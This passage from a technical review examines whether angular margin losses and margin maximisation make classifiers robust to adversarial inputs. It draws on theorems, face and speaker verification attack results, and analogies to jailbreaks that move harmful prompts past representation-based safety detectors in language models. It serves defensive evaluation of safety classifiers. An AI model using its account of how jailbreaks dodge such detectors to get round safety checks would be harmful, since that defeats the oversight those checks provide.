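These solutions are called KKT points, and they need not be true minima. The problem has the same form as the hard-margin SVM problem, with θ in place of w. In an SVM, making ‖w‖ small widens the input margin because ‖w‖ is also the rate at which the score changes with the input. This doesn't carry over to the network, where ‖θ‖ is only the total size of the parameters, and a network with smaller parameters can be easier to attack.

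Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with two small constructions. The training set has 10,000 inputs in 10,000 dimensions, where input i is 100 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. Half the inputs have the label +1 and half −1. Both networks have one neuron for each input, with v equal to that input's label. In network A, neuron j outputs max(0, 0.02xⱼ − 1), where xⱼ is coordinate j. In network B, it outputs max(0, 0.01xⱼ). Both networks give every training input a score equal to its label.

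An attacker has to move some coordinate by at least 50 to flip a decision in network A, because until then the right neuron stays on and all the others stay off. In network B, the other neurons are exactly at the point of switching on. If the attacker raises the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the opposite label by 0.04 each, each neuron contributes 0.0004, and together they shift the score by 2, from +1 to −1. This change has a length of only 2.83, and half of it is enough to reach the boundary.

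| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| ‖θ‖² | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Change needed to reach the boundary | 50 | about 1.4 |
| Largest slope anywhere (L) | 2 | 1 |
| Input margin guaranteed by L | 0.5 | 1 |

Network B has the smaller parameters, so it solves the margin problem better, although it is far less robust. The last two rows show that the Lipschitz inequality also gives this fragile network the better guarantee, because L covers all inputs, including distant ones that switch on every neuron at once. Near its training inputs, network A has a slope of only 0.02, so a small L is enough for robustness but isn't necessary.

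### The two theorems

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers training inputs of length √d in d dimensions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The number of examples m must be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between two inputs, and both labels must be reasonably common. Then, at every KKT point, a single vector added to or subtracted from each input according to its label flips the decision on every training example, however many neurons the network has. The vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/m).

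The proof uses the fact that each neuron's weights at a KKT point are a combination of the training inputs. Moving an input along the sum of the opposite-label examples minus the sum of the same-label examples pushes many neurons slightly in the wrong direction at once. Network B fails in the same way.

The proof constructs a robust network for the same data. If no dot product between different examples is larger than d/2, each example can have its own neuron, with weights that point towards it and constants chosen so that w·x + b is 1 on that example and at most −1 on all the others. These weights have length 4/√d, so a perturbation of length √d/8 changes w·x + b by at most 1/2. The right neuron therefore stays on, the others stay off, and the decision doesn't change. If the examples are nearly perpendicular and m grows in proportion to d, the fragile network fails at a roughly constant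 perturbation size, while the robust one tolerates larger perturbations as d increases.

This theorem covers only training examples and requires fewer of them than there are dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are close to perpendicular, each example is a centre plus random noise, and all examples in a cluster share a label. With enough training examples to include every cluster, each KKT point classifies nearly all new examples correctly. Yet one fixed vector, no longer than a constant times √(d/k), flips the classification of nearly all of them. Another two-layer network is just as accurate on this data and withstands any perturbation of length up to √d/8.

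If k grows roughly like √d, a 10,000-fold increase in d raises the robust network's tolerance 100-fold, but the size of the perturbation that fools the trained network grows only about 10-fold. Frei and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks respond near an example. The robust network responds only to changes along one cluster's direction, while the trained network responds to changes along all k, which an attacker can combine. If the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is more robust than the trained network.

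The clusters in this theorem are far apart in the input space itself, so the fragility doesn't come from classes that are hard to tell apart. Accuracy on new data is also nearly perfect, so checking only separation and ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### How far this is from practice

The theorems refute the general argument that maximising a margin on well-separated data must make a network robust. They don't prove that angular margin training fails, because they don't cover angular margin losses. Their margin is the network's score relative to the size of its parameters, and the training they consider sets no target angle.

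The networks are also much simpler than real ones, with two layers and no attention. The data in both theorems are nearly perpendicular, and the clustered data can be separated by a flat boundary, which is rarely true of raw images or text. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so they describe how the perturbation scales but not its size for any particular network.

Training also has to continue for a very long time before the parameters get close to a KKT point. Vardi and colleagues trained with an increasing step size until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond the point where training normally stops. On randomly generated data in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, their fixed vector still worked even with many more examples than the theorem allows. It flipped every example on the margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set, and it was much shorter than √d. Changing the number of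 neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Averaging* that the weakness can appear without such extreme training. They analysed ordinary gradient descent over a finite time, starting from small weights, on clusters with exactly perpendicular centres. Each neuron learned roughly the average of many cluster centres instead of a single centre, and the network was again vulnerable to perturbations of around √(d/k).

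The result depends on the design of the network. Min and Vidal (2024) proved in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that, on similar clustered data, the same kind of training makes a two-layer network robust if the network uses a polynomial version of ReLU instead of the usual one.

More detailed labels can also improve robustness. Li and colleagues proved that if a network learns to predict the individual cluster, not just which of two classes it belongs to, the resulting two-class decision is robust to perturbations on the order of √d, the best possible scale. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, more detailed labels also improved robustness without adversarial training. "Harmful" and "benign" are coarse labels that each cover many kinds of request. Labelling the kinds of harm separately might therefore help more than pushing two large groups further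 apart, although for language models this is only an analogy from much smaller networks.

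## How angular margin losses work

Face-recognition researchers developed angular margin losses between 2016 and 2018 by changing one term in the standard training loss for classifiers.

### From scores to angles

The last layer of a classifier has a weight vector Wⱼ for each class j. It gives a representation x the score Wⱼ·x, usually plus a constant, which these methods drop. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability for the correct class k:

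loss = −ln [ exp(Wₖ·x) / Σⱼ exp(Wⱼ·x) ]

With two classes, the loss depends only on how much the correct class's score exceeds the other's. A difference of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, and a difference of 5 gives 0.007.

The score Wⱼ·x also equals ‖Wⱼ‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θⱼ, where θⱼ is the angle between the representation and the class's weight vector. Training can therefore increase one class's lead over another by making the vectors longer, without changing any angle. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Learning Towards the Largest Margins* that this loss can get arbitrarily close to its minimum even if two class directions are almost the same.

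The remedy is to rescale every weight vector to length 1 and every representation to a fixed length s, called the scale. Each score is then s cos θⱼ, which depends only on the angle. This also suits face recognition. *AdaCos* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) points out that face recognition systems compare two photographs by the cosine between their representations, which ordinary softmax training doesn't directly optimise.

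### Three ways to add a margin

Normalised softmax classifies an example correctly when its angle to its own class direction is smaller than its angle to any other. Margin losses lower the score of the correct class during training, so the example needs a smaller angle to get the same loss. There is no margin at test time, so the boundary between two classes is still halfway between their directions.

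*Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2016) introduced L-Softmax, which multiplies the angle θ between an example and its correct class direction by a whole number m, replacing cos θ with cos(mθ). If the weight vectors have equal lengths, an example meets the margin when mθ is smaller than its angle to every other class direction. With m = 2, its angle to its own class direction must be less than half its angle to any other.

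A cosine starts rising again after 180 degrees, so cos(mθ) falls only until θ reaches 180/m degrees. To keep the function falling at larger angles, L-Softmax uses (−1)ⁿcos(mθ) − 2n, where n is the number of whole steps of 180/m degrees in θ. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) keeps this function and fixes the weight vectors at length 1, but lets the lengths of the representations vary.

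SphereFace was hard to train, so its developers had to mix its loss with ordinary softmax. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) estimated that this mixture reduced the effective margin m from 4 to about 1.5. *SphereFace Revived* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) described the training instability as severe and proposed a more stable version.

The additive margin loss, AM-Softmax, avoids the problem by subtracting a constant from the cosine. The correct class gets the score s(cos θ − m), and the example meets the margin when cos θ − m is larger than the cosine for every other class. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same formula. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) added the constant to the angle instead, which gives the score s cos(θ + m). The example meets this margin when θ + m is smaller than its angle to every other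 class. An ArcFace margin is therefore a fixed number of degrees, whereas the angle corresponding to a CosFace margin varies with the position of the example.

### A worked example

Suppose the harmful and benign classes have opposite directions, the scale is 10, and the ArcFace margin is 0.5 radians (28.6 degrees). A harmful example 80 degrees from the harmful direction is therefore 100 degrees from the benign one.

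Under normalised softmax its scores are 10 cos 80° = 1.74 and 10 cos 100° = −1.74. The correct class leads by 3.47 and the loss is about 0.03, so training moves the example very little. ArcFace lowers the correct class's score to 10 cos 108.6° = −3.20. The correct class then trails by 1.46, and the loss is about 1.67.

The example meets the margin when θ + 28.6° is at most 180° − θ, so θ can be at most 75.7 degrees. This limit is 14.3 degrees short of the midplane at 90 degrees. The table gives the same calculation for all three kinds of margin, using the margin sizes that worked best for Deng and colleagues.

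| Loss | Score of the correct class | Margin m | Margin met within | Loss at 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | s cos θ | none | 90° | 0.03 |
| SphereFace, normalised | s cos(mθ) | 1.35 | 76.6° | 1.58 |
| CosFace, AM-Softmax | s(cos θ − m) | 0.35 | 79.9° | 0.71 |
| ArcFace | s cos(θ + m) | 0.5 radians | 75.7° | 1.67 |

When an example is 75.7 degrees from its class direction, the ArcFace loss is still 0.69, because the two scores are tied. The loss falls to 0.005 at 60 degrees and keeps falling until the example points exactly along its class direction. An SVM's hinge loss stops falling once an example meets the margin. Li, Nai and Wang (2021) therefore conclude in *Real Additive Margin Softmax for Speaker Verification* that AM-Softmax isn't true max-margin training. In their version, a rival class stops affecting the training of an example once the score for the correct class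 exceeds the rival's score by the margin.

A class can meet the margin and still be spread out. In the ArcFace example, two harmful prompts can both meet it and be 151 degrees apart, while a harmful and a benign prompt may be only 28.6 degrees apart. Liu and colleagues designed SphereFace to make the largest angle within a class smaller than the smallest angle between classes. ArcFace with two opposite directions would need a margin of at least 90 degrees to achieve this.

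### Choosing the scale and the margin

If the scale is too small, even an example exactly on its class direction has a substantial loss. With two classes in opposite directions and a scale of 1, such an example still gets a 12% probability of belonging to the other class. The problem is worse with many classes. Zhang and colleagues observed that the angles to wrong classes stay near 90 degrees throughout training on faces. With 20,000 people and a scale of 10, a perfectly aligned face would then get a probability of only about 52% for the correct person.

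If the scale is too large, softmax without a margin gives the correct class a probability near 1 even for examples barely on the correct side of the boundary, so those examples have little influence on training. A large scale also magnifies the penalty for missing a margin. For an example on the midplane, the ArcFace loss from the worked example is 4.8 at a scale of 10 and about 31 at a scale of 64, a common setting for face recognition.

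Settings for face recognition don't transfer directly to a two-class problem. Zhang and colleagues derive a fixed scale of √2 × ln(C − 1) for C classes, which is zero when C is 2. They assume that an example is at about 90 degrees to the directions of the wrong classes, but with two well-separated classes the angle is nearly 180 degrees. The CosFace analysis gives a minimum scale that covers this case. If the two class directions are opposite, the scale must be at least 2.3 for an example exactly along its class direction to get a probability of 99%.

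A larger margin is harder to meet, and eventually impossible. An example's angles to two class directions can't differ by more than the angle between those directions. If two classes are 28 degrees apart, no example can meet an ArcFace margin of 28.6 degrees. If they are 30 degrees apart, an example directly between them has to lie within 0.7 degrees of its own class direction to meet that margin.

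Training can fail at margins well below that limit. Wang and colleagues found that CosFace training didn't converge with margins above 0.45, and they warn that large margins make training more sensitive to noisy data. AM-Softmax did train at 0.5, with a smaller network and a scale of 30 instead of 64. Its accuracy at identifying a person among a million other faces rose from 70.8% at a margin of 0.25 to 72.5% at 0.35, then fell to 71.6% at 0.5.

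### The widest separation of K classes

Two directions can be at most 180 degrees apart, and the limit is smaller with more classes. If K class directions are vectors of length 1, the squared length of their sum is K plus the sum of the cosines of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. This squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K − 1). The closest pair has a cosine at least as large as the average, so no arrangement can bring every pair below this value.

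The smallest angle between any two of K class directions is as large as possible when the directions sum to zero and are equally far apart. They then point to the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. This arrangement requires at least K − 1 dimensions.

| Classes | Cosine between directions | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° |
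| 4 | −1/3 | 109.5° |
| 15 | −1/14 | 94.1° |
| 101 | −1/100 | 90.6° |

Zhou and colleagues proved that the normalised margin losses share this optimum if the classes have equal numbers of examples and there are enough dimensions. At that optimum, every example lies exactly on its class direction. The kind of margin therefore mainly affects how training proceeds and how close it gets to the optimum. When class sizes are unequal, the margins can become much smaller. Zhou and colleagues counter this with a penalty that keeps the sum of the class directions at zero. Ordinary traffic contains very unequal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and the penalty would keep their two class directions opposite.

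### Results on faces, speech and driving

Deng and colleagues used each loss to train the same 50-layer network on the same half-million photographs. They then had each trained network decide whether two new photographs showed the same person. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on three test collections.

| Training loss | Everyday photographs | Front view against profile | Different ages |
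|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.08 | 94.39 | 92.33 |
| Normalised softmax | 98.56 | 89.79 | 88.72 |
| Triplet loss | 98.98 | 91.90 | 89.98 |
| SphereFace | 99.11 | 94.38 | 91.70 |
| CosFace | 99.51 | 95.44 | 94.56 |
| ArcFace | 99.53 | 95.56 | 95.15 |

ArcFace's advantage over ordinary softmax was largest on the harder collections. Normalising without a margin lowered accuracy, so the improvement came from adding the margin. With a larger network and 5.8 million training images, ArcFace reached 99.83% accuracy on the everyday photographs.

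The losses have since spread to other fields. *TEMPEST* (Musgrove, Powers et al., 2026) used ArcFace to identify truck drivers from steering, braking and heart rate. It trained a network on the first 80% of each drive and tested it on the rest. Accuracy among 45 drivers was 91.2%, compared with 57.4% for the same kind of network trained with a triplet loss.

In a second dataset, with ten drivers, the same method identified 99.99% of randomly held-out samples but only 41% to 66% of samples from a new drive. The new drives involved no attacker, so ordinary variation alone can undo a separation that looks nearly perfect on data resembling the training set.

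*Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (Fang, He and Jiang, 2026) used an ArcFace margin of 0.2 to recognise which of 35 languages someone is speaking. Accuracy averaged over languages was 86.0%, compared with 40.3% for the official baseline. The baseline also used ArcFace, so the difference probably comes mostly from the better pre-trained network. Replacing ArcFace with Li, Nai and Wang's loss barely changed the average accuracy and slightly improved the matching of new languages.

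### What the loss leaves unconstrained

As the earlier toy networks showed, the loss depends only on angles at the training examples. It has no term for how the network behaves on inputs between or around those examples, such as a slight rewording of a harmful prompt.

Wang and colleagues argue that CosFace is more robust than normalised softmax because a small perturbation near the boundary is less likely to change the decision. This holds for perturbations of the representation, but an attacker changes the input.

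Angles also don't measure the length of the representation. A vector 14.3 degrees from the midplane is about a quarter of its own length away from it. If the vector's length is 1, a shift of about 0.25 in the right direction reaches the midplane, and if the length is 100, it takes a shift of about 25. The loss is the same in both cases because the network rescales the vectors to the same length before computing it.

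Even without an attacker, the gap on training examples can overstate the gap on new ones. Deng and colleagues measured the angle from each person's average representation to the nearest other person's. On training faces, this angle was 65.8 degrees with ArcFace and 59.2 with normalised softmax. On new people, the angles were 66.6 and 65.6 degrees, so ArcFace's advantage shrank from 6.6 degrees to 1.0. ArcFace did cluster each new person's photographs more tightly, with an average angle from that person's mean of 28.1 degrees, compared with 34.0 for normalised softmax.

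### Harmful and benign as classes

With two classes, the ideal solution gives every harmful prompt the same direction and every benign prompt the opposite one. Sharing a direction makes sense for photographs of one person, but benign prompts have little in common except that they aren't harmful. The vectors for a soup recipe request and a tax law question would have to point the same way. If the model used those vectors to write its answers, it could no longer distinguish the two requests by direction. Applying the loss to a separate projection of the representation would avoid this, but then the loss wouldn't directly constrain the vectors that the model uses.

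Benign prompts also start out more widely spread in angle than harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer found a roughly tenfold difference, though the harmful prompts in that study were similarly worded, and real ones are probably more varied. The study's detector learns the usual range of angles from benign prompts alone and flags anything outside it, so the harmful prompts don't need to form a single class.

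The labels are another difficulty. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the representations of Llama 3.1 8B and scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items flagged. The classifiers scored 99.1% on one dataset but 82.7% and 83.5% on two others. Dedicated safety models with about 7 billion parameters scored between 82% and 90% on those two. Disputed labels could partly explain the lower scores, though the harder datasets may also contain subtler cases.

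A margin loss pushes harder on the prompts whose labels people dispute. In the worked example, a prompt on the midplane has a loss of 0.69 under normalised softmax and 4.80 under ArcFace, whichever label it has. If two annotators disagree about such a prompt, training pushes it strongly towards whichever label the dataset records.

Wrong labels also distort the measured results. After Deng and colleagues corrected a large face test set by hand, ArcFace's accuracy at identifying people rose from 81.0% to 98.4%, and CosFace's rose from 80.6% to 97.9%. The two losses differed by less than half a point both before and after the correction.

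Researchers disagree about whether a hard margin causes overfitting. Liu and colleagues argued in 2016 that a more difficult target helps prevent it. Wu and Wang (2019), in *Angular Learning*, argue that forcing mislabelled or unusual examples into the centre of a class makes a network generalise worse. Their evidence is thin, because on small pictures of clothing ArcFace's error rate was 6.27%, between softmax's 6.30% and their own loss's 6.04%. Their loss also produces very compact classes, so compactness alone can't explain why ArcFace did worse than it. The risk of overfitting still seems greater for a "benign" class than for a face, because "benign" covers so many different things.

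One alternative is to stop pulling benign examples towards their class direction once they meet the margin, as Li, Nai and Wang's loss does. If the two class directions are opposite and the cosine margin is 0.35, benign prompts could then lie anywhere within 79.9 degrees of their class direction without being pulled closer. Another is to label 14 kinds of harm separately, though benign prompts would still form a single class. With 15 classes instead of two, the largest equal angle between class directions would fall from 180 degrees to 94. That need not make the classifier easier to attack, since more detailed labels made the small networks in *Feature Averaging* more robust.

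## Face recognition models trained with angular margins

Researchers have been attacking face recognition networks trained with angular margins for years, so these networks are the most direct test of whether the margin improves robustness. Some researchers still expect that it does. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which tests several face matchers, describes ArcFace as harder to attack because its loss separates identities more clearly.

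Checking this requires networks that differ only in their loss. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* (Yang et al., 2020) came closest with its RobFR benchmark, which includes five models that share the same 50-layer architecture, IResNet50, but use different losses. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison.

### Dodging and impersonation

A face verification system accepts two photographs as the same person if the cosine between their representations exceeds a threshold. An attacker may alter a photograph so that it no longer matches other photographs of the same person, which is called dodging, or so that it matches someone else, which is called impersonation. A person on a watch list would want to dodge, and a person trying to unlock someone else's phone would want to impersonate.

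For each pair of photographs, an attack searches for the smallest change to one photograph that flips the decision. Yang and colleagues report the median of these changes, which is an upper estimate of the median input margin. Half of the pairs needed a smaller change, so the median describes a typical pair, not the weakest one.

Each model in the benchmark has its own threshold, and a lower threshold makes impersonation easier and dodging harder even if the network stays the same.

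### Five losses on one architecture

The table gives results for the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, a white-box method that searches for the smallest successful change to the input, measured by Euclidean distance. Larger numbers mean a more robust model.

| Training loss | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| SphereFace | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| AM-Softmax | 0.74 | 0.49 |
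| CosFace | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ArcFace | 0.81 | 0.62 |

AM-Softmax and CosFace have the same loss formula, but their models differ by 0.11 on dodging and 0.06 on impersonation. These differences must come from the training settings or from chance, so they give a rough idea of how much such figures vary for reasons other than the loss. All five dodging results lie within 0.15 of one another, with softmax in the middle, so the loss made no clear difference to dodging.

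Impersonation was easier with every margin loss than with softmax. The image change needed was 11% smaller with SphereFace, 13% with ArcFace, 23% with CosFace and 31% with AM-Softmax. Yang and colleagues found impersonation hardest with softmax under every attack they tried, whether they measured the change by Euclidean distance or by the largest change to any pixel value. But every comparison uses the same softmax model, so if that model happened to be unusually robust, all four margin losses would look worse than they are. The deficits for SphereFace and ArcFace are also not much larger than the gap between CosFace and AM-Softmax, which have the same formula.

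The thresholds may explain part of the pattern. CosFace and ArcFace resisted dodging attacks better than softmax but impersonation attacks worse, which is what a lower threshold would produce. Thresholds can't explain the whole pattern, because SphereFace and AM-Softmax did worse than softmax on both attacks.

Attackers can fool face models by turning a representation through a small angle. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) reports that open-source face models typically have a threshold of about 0.2, which corresponds to 78 degrees. Photographs of different people are usually around 90 degrees apart, so an impersonator has to turn the representation by only about 12 degrees. Someone trying to avoid being recognised has to turn it further. In Deng and colleagues' ArcFace network, photographs of new people were 28 degrees from the average for the same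 person, which puts two photographs of one person roughly 39 degrees apart and leaves about another 39 degrees to the threshold.

On these figures, dodging requires turning the representation about three times as far as impersonation does, yet the input change in the ArcFace row is only 1.3 times as large. The comparison is rough because the angles and input changes come from different networks, but it suggests that an attacker can turn a representation by the same angle with a much smaller input change in some directions than in others, and the loss has no term for this difference.

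CosFace and ArcFace are still more accurate on ordinary photographs, but they are not more robust.

### Harmful content passing as benign

A jailbreak, which gets a harmful request past a safety system, can resemble dodging or impersonation, depending on what the system compares the request with. If the system flags whatever looks like known harmful requests, the jailbreak is dodging, because the attacker only has to move the request out of the harmful cluster, and it can end up almost anywhere else. If the system accepts only what looks like known benign requests, as Llorente-Saguer's detector does, the jailbreak is closer to impersonation, because the attacker has to reach a particular region. The benign region is much larger than the region around one person's face, though, so it should be easier to reach.

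With two classes and a single boundary, leaving one class means entering the other, so the distinction disappears. Simko and colleagues' method seems to fall in between, because an attacker has to move the request away from the harmful cluster while leaving the model able to write a coherent answer.

For most designs, a jailbreak seems more like dodging than impersonation. Angular margins made no clear difference to dodging, and they made impersonation easier. These face recognition results are evidence only by analogy, but neither result supports the idea that a wider angular gap stops jailbreaks.

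### Adversarial training made a larger difference

Yang and colleagues also tested face models with adversarial training, using the same architecture and the same measure.

| Adversarially trained model | Dodging | Impersonation | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 2.06 | 2.14 | 91.3% |
| ArcFace | 1.86 | 2.35 | 87.7% |

Attackers needed changes two to four times as large as those needed against ordinary models trained with the same losses. No choice of loss improved robustness nearly as much. The drop in accuracy was severe, since ordinary face models get more than 99% of such decisions right and guessing would get 50%. Some of the drop may come from the training data, CASIA-WebFace, which has about half a million photographs and is small by the standards of face recognition.

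Adding ArcFace to adversarial training made impersonation about 10% harder and dodging about 10% easier, the reverse of its effect under ordinary training. Both differences are smaller than those between the AM-Softmax and CosFace models, so they may not reflect a real effect. Accuracy was also 3.6 points lower with ArcFace.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a face model's architecture matters more for its robustness than its loss does. Their evidence on whether a margin improves robustness is weak, because they trained one model per loss, give no error bars, and used attacks from 2020 or earlier. A stronger attack could only lower the figures in the tables, but it might lower some more than others and change the ranking.

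*Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) also supports training on adversarial inputs. It describes attacks on ArcFace networks trained on three face datasets. Starting from 13,233 photographs, the attacker passed as the target almost every time. An extra training term lowered the success rate considerably but also slightly reduced accuracy. The term contains a margin but applies it to perturbed inputs found by a search during training, so it is closer to adversarial training than to ArcFace.

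### What the threshold hides

In 2025 Kim and colleagues retested four adversarially trained models from the RobFR library. They set each model's threshold so that it accepted 0.1% of pairs of different people. They attacked the models with a black-box method that sends many queries and uses the similarity scores to find which changes help. PGD-AT and TRADES, in the table, are two common methods of adversarial training.

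| Model | Threshold (cosine) | Genuine pairs accepted | Successful impersonations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ArcFace | 0.590 | 38.9% | 2.3% |
| PGD-AT, CosFace | 0.484 | 28.5% | 1.6% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 0.918 | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 0.768 | 51.9% | 3.7% |

The impersonation results in the last column look excellent because the system rejects most of its legitimate users, as the column before it shows. A filter that refused most benign prompts would look robust to jailbreaks for the same reason.

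Yang and colleagues reported a median successful change for adversarially trained models, which means their white-box attack succeeded on at least half of the pairs. The black-box attack had much less information and probably failed to find changes that exist, so its low success rates also don't mean that adversarial inputs are rare.

The thresholds show how little these networks separate people by angle. For the TRADES model with ArcFace, a threshold of 0.918 means that one in a thousand pairs of different people had representations within 23 degrees of each other. The usual threshold in ordinary face models is 78 degrees. Adversarial training seems to have made the representation less sensitive to changes in the photograph, including those that distinguish one person from another. These models have larger input margins than ordinary ones, although different people's representations can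 be much closer together.

Relaxing the threshold makes attacks succeed more often, even though the network is unchanged. At the threshold that gave the best accuracy, the PGD-AT model with ArcFace accepted 84% of genuine pairs and 7% of strangers. When Kim and colleagues tried fake faces prepared using a different network, the success rate rose from at most 4% to between 9% and 40%, depending on the group of faces they worked from. For the TRADES model with ArcFace, it rose from at most 12% to between 47% and 83%. Some of these successes are not due to the attack, because the TRADES model now accepted 17% of strangers anyway.

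### A stricter margin and a certified model

The most favourable recent result for angular margins comes from the same researchers. Kim and colleagues changed ArcFace to also apply a margin to the wrong classes, using cos(θ − m) for them and cos(θ + m) for the right one. An example must then be closer in angle to its own class direction than to any other by 2m instead of m. They also computed the cosines separately on two random halves of each vector, to keep a few entries from dominating.

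The resulting model had a threshold of 0.3 to 0.4. Faces generated by the researchers' own attack matched the target 3% to 16% of the time on this model, compared with 97% to 100% on two ordinary models, one of which shared its architecture.

This is a large effect, but the reason for it is unclear. The attack uses the target's similarity scores to steer a different network that belongs to the attacker. Kim and colleagues suspect that it fails on adversarially trained models because their scores are distributed so differently from those of the attacker's network. A model trained with an unusual loss could resist the attack for the same reason, in which case an attacker with white-box access, or with a network trained using the same loss, would have less trouble.

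A margin can also be combined with control over the Lipschitz constant. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, showed that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can guarantee robustness in face verification as well as classification. The guaranteed radius was very small for typical face recognition systems, so Paik and colleagues developed another training method that gives larger ones. Their released model uses a variant of the cosine margin loss.

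Kim and colleagues tested this model too. It was far more usable than the adversarially trained ones, accepting 84% of genuine pairs when it accepted 0.1% of strangers. The black-box attack succeeded 26% of the time, though with changes well beyond the usual limits, and the generated faces succeeded 76% to 91% of the time. Neither result contradicts the guarantee, which covers small changes to a given photograph. Like jailbreaks, the generated faces don't have to stay close to a starting input.

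### A competition with unseen attacks

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes a competition in which teams defended face recognition systems against attacks they hadn't seen. The organisers prepared the attacks on an ArcFace model, without access to the competing networks, and then applied them to those networks. A FaceNet model, an older design, won after its team added a simple blur to every image. The only adversarially trained entry came last, but it had an error rate of 39% even on unaltered faces, so its result is weak evidence about adversarial training done well.

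Dodging worked better than impersonation against the three leading entries. One attack on the winner succeeded 41% of the time for dodging and 20% for impersonation, and another succeeded 14% of the time for dodging and 6% for impersonation. In RobFR, by contrast, impersonation required a smaller change than dodging for all five ordinary models. The difference is probably due to how much the attacker knew about the network. An attacker who can't see the network may be able to dodge with almost any disruption, but impersonating a chosen person requires a shift in one particular direction, which is hard to arrange. An outsider attacking a language model is in a similar position, which is another reason to treat dodging as the closer parallel.

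The entries differed in architecture, training and preprocessing, so the competition can't show which loss is more robust. In one of the cruder attacks it also included, corrupting the most significant bits of the pixel values let dodgers avoid recognition 82% of the time against the winner and almost every time against the runner-up.

### Speaker verification

Speaker verification compares voice recordings in the same way, and researchers in the field use ArcFace's loss under the name AAM-Softmax. *The Achilles' Heel of Angular Margins* (2026) calls this loss a dominant method in the field, but *SVeritas* (2025), a benchmark that includes adversarial attacks, describes existing robustness tests of speaker verification systems as inadequate.

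Villalba, Zhang and Dehak (2020), in *x-Vectors Meet Adversarial Attacks*, attacked three of the best architectures of the time and found all of them highly vulnerable to white-box attacks. The added noise was 30 to 60 decibels quieter than the speech, or about 3% to 0.1% of its amplitude. Attacks prepared on smaller networks also worked on a larger one whose internals the attacker couldn't see.

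More recent results are no better. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses ECAPA-TDNN, a network that developers normally train with an additive angular margin. Without an attack, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers) was 1.25%. White-box attacks raised it to between 27% and 34% with 10 steps, and to about 81% with 200 steps. Guessing would give 50%, so after the longer attacks strangers mostly matched better than genuine speakers. Testing with only 10 steps would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

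Cleaning the recordings first with AudioPure, which uses a generative model to remove the added noise, helped a great deal. It kept the equal error rate below 4% under all of these attacks, but raised it to 2.9% on unaltered speech. The speaker network and its margin were unchanged.

Experiments on adversarial attacks against speaker recognition systems mostly vary something other than the margin, so they can't isolate its effect. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) compares the vulnerability of four architectures trained with large-margin losses such as AAM-Softmax. The two systems in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) have margins of 0.3 and 0.2, but they also differ in architecture and in how they score a match.

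*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) compared the same system with and without AAM-Softmax. The threat was spoofed speech, such as a synthetic voice, rather than a perturbation found by search. Adding AAM-Softmax helped most when the scoring emphasised telling real speakers apart, and helped less consistently under the default scoring.

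## Image defences that only spread classes apart

Face recognition researchers adopted angular margins to improve accuracy. In 2019, two groups working on image classifiers spread classes apart to defend against adversarial inputs. Neither used an angular margin loss, but both aimed for the same geometry, with each class compact and far from the others. Both reported that their networks still classified about 30% of images correctly under attacks that reduced ordinary networks' accuracy to almost zero. In independent tests a year later, accuracy under attack was close to zero for both.

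### Learned class centres

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that adversarial perturbations exist mainly because the representations of different classes lie too close together. Their prototype conformity loss gives each class a centre, which the network learns during training. For an example with representation f and correct class y, the loss is

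‖f − c_y‖ − average over the other classes j of (‖f − cⱼ‖ + ‖c_y − cⱼ‖),

where c_y and cⱼ are class centres. The first term pulls the example towards its own centre. The rest pushes both the example and its centre away from the other centres. Mustafa and colleagues add this to the usual cross-entropy loss and apply it at three depths of a 110-layer network.

They justify the loss by considering every representation that an attacker can reach from one input within the budget. These representations form a region, and λ is the largest distance from the centre of any such region to its edge. If the closest examples of different classes are more than 2λ apart, their regions don't overlap and the attacker can't change the decision. The argument is sound and close to the Lipschitz inequality, since λ is at most L times the budget.

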